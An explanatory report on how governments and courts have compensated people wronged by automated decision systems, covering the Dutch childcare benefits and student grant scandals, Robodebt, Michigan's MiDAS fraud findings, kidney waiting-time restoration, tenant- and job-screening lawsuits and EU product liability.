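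Comparing complaint counts between groups can be misleading, because groups differ in how readily they complain. If a tool wrongly rejects 100 men and 200 women, and 10% of the men but only 5% of the women complain, the company gets ten complaints from each group even though the tool wronged twice as many women.

Somebody also has to collect the complaints, because twenty small employers might each get one about the same tool and none would see a pattern. Colorado's disclosures could help, since an applicant can find out the tool's developer and version, and the attorney general could match complaints from different employers. The new law doesn't require this matching, and two-fifths of one employee's time would cover little of the work.

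A deployer could learn more by also reviewing a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged, as the inspector general did. If about 13% of refusals are wrong, a sample of 174 would measure that share to within about five percentage points. Comparing two groups takes a larger sample, with about 196 refusals from each needed to detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 20% at the usual 80% power. Reviewers would find some people who deserved a reversal but had never asked for one, and the deployer could offer it to them.

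## Compensation after large-scale harm

Reviewing decisions one at a time is too slow when the same process has wronged tens of thousands of people. Someone has to find them all, decide what each is owed and pay it. Governments have had to do this after four well-documented failures, two in the Netherlands, one in Australia and one in the US state of Michigan. Only one of the four involved machine learning, and even in that case a harsh repayment rule caused much of the harm.

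### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to score applications for risk and pick some for staff to examine. The model's features included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Staff then applied an all-or-nothing rule. If a family had received €10,000 and could not prove that it had paid the last €100 of its own share of the costs, it had to repay the full €10,000. Staff also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from paying in affordable instalments.

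In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised her managers in a memo to compensate one group of parents, but they did not act on it. The national ombudsman criticised the same group's treatment that August, and journalists uncovered many more cases from 2018. The first parents received compensation in December 2019. A year later the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of the payments.

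By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of official answers to questions from the lower house of parliament. About 60% of them got exactly €30,000 after a full assessment, and the average was about €40,400. The whole operation had cost €6.9 billion, including just over €1.7 billion for this basic compensation. The rest went on clearing parents' debts, helping their children and running the schemes, among other things.

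The government decided cases much more slowly than it promised money. Judges had ordered it 17,937 times to decide a parent's case by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines (79%). About 19,000 parents had claimed for losses beyond the basic amount, such as a lost home or job, and only 3,300 had a final answer by March 2026.

The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, a target that the Tweede Kamer's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026) describes as under pressure. An independent foundation that handles many of the claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At 675 a month, the foundation would complete about 10,000 claims in the 15 months from October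 2026, which would take until the summer of 2029 at the current pace.

The number of people with a claim may also grow. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the State liable for harm to the children of one victim. A week later, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) questioned the state secretary about the ruling. The children already have their own support scheme, but a right to full damages could cost far more.

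### Robodebt

Australia's scheme went wrong without using machine learning. From 2015 the government compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported with the annual income in their tax records. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, which the tax records did not show, so the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

Averaging annual income works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a casual worker earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The system spreads the A$13,000 over the whole year, at A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of those 13 fortnights. The government then demands A$2,600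 from a worker who owes nothing. To dispute the debt, the worker has to find payslips that may be several years old.

Recipients began to complain publicly in late 2016, but the government defended the scheme until November 2019, when it conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The Federal Court later found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 per person.

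The government held records of who had paid, so it could refund people without asking them to apply. It paid most of the refunds in late 2020, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. In September 2022 it added A$112 million, roughly the interest people could have earned on the money they had paid. Neither payment compensated anyone for distress. A public inquiry published a scathing report in July 2023, and the claimants' lawyers used its findings to appeal against their own settlement, according to The Conversation's timeline of the case.

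The appeal ended in a second settlement, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. This time people had to register, and those who missed the final deadline of 15 May 2026 get nothing, even if the government has their address and a full record of what it took from them. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people registered. The average payment would be A$3,800 if all of them qualify.

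The two rounds of payments show how many people a registration requirement can exclude. The refunds went to about 381,000 people, and the new compensation will reach at most a third as many. The two groups are not identical, and some people may have decided they had suffered no further harm. But it is unlikely that two-thirds of those who received refunds made that choice knowingly.

Gordon Legal, the law firm that ran the case and now administers the payments, planned to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. Claimants who prefer an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The government has promised that the money will not reduce anyone's benefits, but the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says that some exemptions still need legislation.

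### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let software decide that people had committed fraud. Its system, MiDAS, which went into use in October 2013, applied fixed rules to find mismatches between what claimants and employers reported. In some cases it averaged earnings over several weeks, much as Robodebt did. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer within days, the system recorded a finding of fraud.

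Penalties could be four times the disputed amount, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. Michigan took the money from wages and tax refunds. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged no one had double-checked the computer's conclusions.

Claimants' lawyers noticed the pattern and sued in 2015, and the agency stopped issuing automatic findings that year. It re-examined 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong. It had begun refunding people by early 2017 and eventually refunded about $21 million.

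Compensation for the harm took until 2024 and reached few of the victims. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024). About 3,000 of them share the $20 million settlement (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024), an average of about $6,700 each before legal fees.

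The main reason was a deadline in Michigan law, which gave people six months to notify the court of a claim against the state. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court decided that this period began when the state first took someone's money, so only people from whom the state had first collected on or after 9 March 2015 could claim, according to Legal News. By that date the system had been running for 17 months. The people it harmed earliest lost their claims before most of them could have known that the software was at fault. The settlement closed the case, and they can expect no further payment.

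### Student grant checks in the Netherlands

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and some falsely claim to have moved out. From 2012 the student finance agency, DUO, used a score to decide whom to visit at home. A fixed rule gave higher scores to students who were younger, took vocational courses or lived close to their parents. The Dutch data protection authority found that the agency had chosen these factors from "experience and common sense" without an objective justification, as DataGuidance reported.

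The score did not use ethnicity, but the factors it did use were more common among students with a migration background. In June 2023 journalists reported that 97% of the students who had gone to court over the checks had such a background. A spokesman for the agency told DutchNews.nl (2023) that the agency did not know students' backgrounds or select on that basis, and that it had not formally evaluated its fraud strategy since 2012.

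The government then commissioned an audit from the accounting firm PwC, which found in March 2024 that the checks had disproportionately targeted some groups. A non-profit organisation, Algorithm Audit, followed with a comparison using figures from the national statistics office, which has data on students' backgrounds that the agency lacks. The education minister apologised for indirect discrimination, and in November 2024 the cabinet decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from the score since 2012.

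The DUO case is the clearest example of an audit that led to compensation for the people affected. The government reasoned that it had obtained all the evidence unlawfully and so had to cancel every penalty based on it, which meant the audit did not have to show which students were innocent. In February 2025 the government paid the first €200,000 to several dozen students, according to Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025), and it expected to pay about €61 million to some 10,000 people.

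Compensation comes on top of these refunds. Under the plan in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), the agency will offer €2,000 plus interest to each of the roughly 10,000 students it penalised and €500 to each of the about 12,000 it visited but did not penalise. Students don't have to apply. A penalised student can refuse the €2,000 and ask for an individual assessment, but cannot go back to the flat offer if the assessment results in less.

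Up to 4,000 students who were visited during trials between 2009 and 2012 will have to come forward themselves because the agency's records aren't good enough to find them. Some contact details are missing or out of date even for later years, according to the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026). The agency aimed to start paying compensation after the summer of 2026 and finish in 2030. Meanwhile, it picks students for checks at random.

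### How long the money took

| | Childcare benefits | Robodebt | MiDAS | Student grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Machine learning picked cases, staff applied a strict rule | Fixed averaging rule | Fixed rules | Fixed three-factor score |
| First harm | 2005, the earliest benefit year that redress covers | 2015 | October 2013 | 2012, with trials from 2009 |
| First money paid | December 2019 | 2020 | By early 2017 | February 2025 |
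| Years from harm to money | 14, or 6 from the model's introduction | 5 | About 3 | 13 |
| Years from public exposure to money | About 2 | About 4 | About 2 | Under 2 |
| People and amounts | 43,753 parents, €40,400 on average | 381,000 due refunds, A$751m in total, plus A$112m interest | About $21m in refunds, then $20m for about 3,000 people | About 10,000 due refunds, €61m expected |
| Unsettled at the end of 2026 | Thousands of claims for further losses, children's damages | Fixed payments under way, individual assessments from 2028 | Nothing pending, but most victims got only refunds | Most refunds and nearly all compensation |

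In both Dutch cases, most of the delay came before the public knew anything was wrong. The student grant agency could have run a test like PwC's at any time after 2012, and a test in the first year would have spared students far more harm than faster payments later. With Robodebt, by contrast, people complained within months of its expansion, and the government spent three years defending it.

Measuring redress by the date of the first payment also makes it look faster than it was. A few hundred Dutch parents had received compensation by Christmas 2019, but tens of thousands waited years longer. A better measure would be the date by which half the victims had received most of what they were owed, but none of the four governments seems to publish it.

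### Restoring time on the kidney waiting list

American transplant hospitals corrected a different kind of wrong much faster once they had decided to. Patients who need a kidney usually move up the waiting list the longer they have been on it. Those not yet on dialysis can start accruing waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below, on a scale where healthy young adults score around 100. Doctors estimate it from a blood test using a statistical formula that involves no machine learning. For more than two decades, the common formulas raised the estimate for Black patients.

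One widely used formula for estimating kidney function multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Patients started to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate fell to 20, so a Black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall to 20 / 1.159 = 17.3. If kidney function fell by two points a year, a Black patient started about 1.4 years later than a white patient with the same blood test, age and sex.

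In 2022 the national transplant network banned race-based formulas for estimating kidney function, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost. Each hospital had a year to go through the records of the Black patients on its list, look for old blood tests showing when they would have qualified without the adjustment, and ask the network to move their start dates. It also had to tell all its kidney patients about the policy and tell Black patients whether they had gained time. Patients did not have to apply, prove that they had been harmed or know that the formula existed.

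According to the network's figures, more than 14,300 Black patients had gained an average of about two years by mid-March 2024, and more than 2,800 of them had since received a transplant. This is good evidence that hospitals carried out the correction. The transplant count is weaker evidence of benefit, because many of those 2,800 patients would have got a kidney in that period anyway. Measuring the benefit would require comparing them with other patients over the same months.

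The correction also had drawbacks that a cash payment would not. It added no kidneys, so moving some patients up the waiting list moved others down. Those others had unknowingly benefited from the old formula, but a patient who had expected a kidney soon might still feel wronged. Hospitals could restore waiting time only for patients with an old test result, which favoured people who had regular medical care. The correction gave nothing to patients who died waiting, or whose doctors never referred them because the formula made their kidneys look healthy.

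### Claims against private firms

Governments can decide to compensate everyone harmed, but people harmed by a private company's software usually have to sue, and they first have to find out which company is responsible. In 2021, Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher that would have covered much of the rent. The landlord's management company rejected her because of a score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening firm, and told her it did not accept appeals.

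She and another applicant sued SafeRent in 2022. They argued that its score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent and left out the value of vouchers, so Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower. SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions. The judge let the housing discrimination claim go ahead. The parties settled for about $2.3 million, including legal fees, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. For five years it may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an outside expert acceptable to both sides has validated the scoring method.

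That condition may matter more than the money, because it protects future applicants in other states too. But a settlement sets no precedent. The score is also proprietary, so outsiders still can't tell whether it used machine learning or a fixed formula.

The lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications, could affect far more people. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could still be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it.

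In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over across the country to pursue the age discrimination claim against Workday together. She did not decide whether the company's software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. Federal age discrimination law requires people to opt in to such a case, so anyone who doesn't hear about it, or doesn't know that an employer used Workday, will be left out even if the claimants win.

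Both cases rest on disparate impact, so claimants need statistics showing that a particular practice disadvantages their group, but they don't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. Housing cases then follow the same steps as most hiring cases, ending with proof of a less discriminatory alternative. Employers can defend age cases more easily, because they only have to show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

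The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue over faulty software, though only for certain harms. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems that run on a supplier's own servers. Free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but does have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

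Courts can help claimants prove their case. They can order the developer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume the defect or the causal link when the claimant has shown that it is likely. Developers also stay liable for faults that their own updates introduce after a model is sold.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. According to its preamble, discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability on their own. A patient injured because a diagnostic tool missed a tumour could have a claim under the directive. Joan, who didn't get a job, and a family whose benefit was wrongly cut off by a model would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law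 instead. The European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases, including some about discrimination, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What made redress faster

Automatically identifying the people harmed made the largest difference. It got refunds to several hundred thousand Australians and credited thousands of kidney patients with extra waiting time, and most of these people would probably never have applied. It works only if someone kept records that show who was harmed without a new investigation. Robodebt met this condition because the fault was a formula and the government could look up every debt based on it. The student grant agency meets it for the years since 2012 but not for its earlier trials.

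The Dutch childcare case met neither condition well. Payment records didn't show whether a parent was a victim, because that depended on why an official had demanded the money back. Parents therefore had to come forward, and officials had to read files that sometimes ran to more than a thousand pages. In 2025 it took an average of 91 days just to black out confidential details and hand over a file.

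People wronged by machine learning could be harder to identify than Robodebt victims. If a model unfairly raised one group's scores, an auditor can measure the effect on the group but often can't tell which members would not have been investigated under a fair model. Deployers can make it easier to identify them by keeping each person's data, score and model version, so that someone can run a corrected model on the old cases. The student grant solution of cancelling every decision based on the faulty score works even without those records.

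Flat payments are also faster than individual ones. Robodebt claimants who chose a fixed payment can expect it at least a year before the first individual assessments produce any money. Flat payments are cheaper to administer too. Running Robodebt's second settlement may cost up to A$480 for each registered claimant. The Dutch student scheme has a budget of €80 million, and about half of it is for running costs, or roughly €1,500 for each of the 26,000 people the scheme might cover. Those costs include tracing people, individual assessments and legal advice, and they are high for a scheme whose usual offers are €500 and €2,000.

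The evidence for an independent body is mixed. The transplant network had authority over the hospitals and could set a deadline, which helped. In the Netherlands, an independent committee takes an average of 21 weeks to advise on parents' objections, although the law normally allows 12 weeks for the entire decision. The independent foundation that handles claims for further losses is working at less than half the pace it needs. Independence may matter more for trust than for speed. Some students have questioned whether the agency that discriminated against them can judge their claims objectively. The minister left the claims with the agency because it is already processing the refunds, but offered to pay for independent legal advice.

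### Whether flat payments are fair

The main argument against fast flat payments is that they give some people too much and others too little. Both happened in the childcare case. *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reported that at least 20,000 parents wrongly received €30,000 or more, according to insiders who spoke to the newspaper NRC. These parents would make up nearly half of all recognised victims, and their payments would total at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for people who had been treated unjustly. The government will not reclaim the money.

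The figure of 20,000 comes from seven people who were closely involved in the assessments, and nobody has recounted the cases. It also makes it harder to judge the quick first check, which failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted. If many of those parents were among the 20,000, the quick check may have been more accurate than the full assessment.

At the other extreme, nearly 1,900 parents received more than €90,000 after their full assessment. The flat amount alone would have covered less than a third of what the government decided it owed them.

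The plan to pay €2,000 to students who had been fined will also compensate those who did cheat, which the education minister openly accepts. In a parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, Boomsma (2026) agreed that people wrongly accused of fraud deserve compensation but objected to the plan. The minister answers that the State broke the law in every case, whatever the student had done. That is a good reason to cancel the penalties, since courts often reject unlawfully obtained evidence even against guilty people, but a weaker reason to pay for distress, which was surely worse for students who had told the truth.

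There is a practical answer as well. Suppose a share *r* of recipients deserve nothing, the flat payment is *A*, and checking one person costs *k*. Even a perfect check saves money only if

*r* × *A* > *k*

If half the penalised students had cheated, checking each file would be worthwhile only if it cost less than €1,000, and settling a dispute about where a student lived ten years ago would probably cost more. For Dutch parents, with NRC's figure of 20,000 out of 43,753 and a payment of €30,000, checking would be worthwhile if it cost up to about €13,700 a file. Flat payments without much checking are therefore easy to defend when the sums are small, but getting eligibility right first matters more as the sums grow.

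The risk of underpayment depends on how a scheme treats people who claim more than the flat sum. Dutch parents keep their €30,000 while claiming further losses, so they risk little by asking, and about 19,000 have done so. That protects people with large losses, but it also created the queue they are now waiting in. Penalised students have to give up the flat offer of €2,000 before an assessment begins. A student with an even chance of being awarded €5,000 or €500 would get €2,750 on average, but might sensibly take the certain €2,000. The student scheme will probably finish sooner, partly because it discourages some people with good claims.

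Paying compensation in bands can reduce both overpayment and underpayment without assessing every family's loss. Suppose that of 100 families, 50 lost €5,000 each, 30 lost €30,000 and 20 lost €100,000. Paying each family €30,000 costs €3 million, overpays the first group by €1.25 million and underpays the last by €1.4 million. If records show which families had only small sums taken, the government could pay those 50 families €10,000 each and the others €50,000. The cost is still €3 million, but overpayments and underpayments fall from a total of €2.65 million to €1.85 million.

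Under a Dutch government policy described in a March 2026 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the flat-rate route for further losses no longer assumes extra damage if a parent repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years, unless the parent provides more evidence. But the amount repaid is only a rough guide to the harm. A parent who lost a home because of a €1,900 debt would start in the lowest band and have to prove the rest of the damage.
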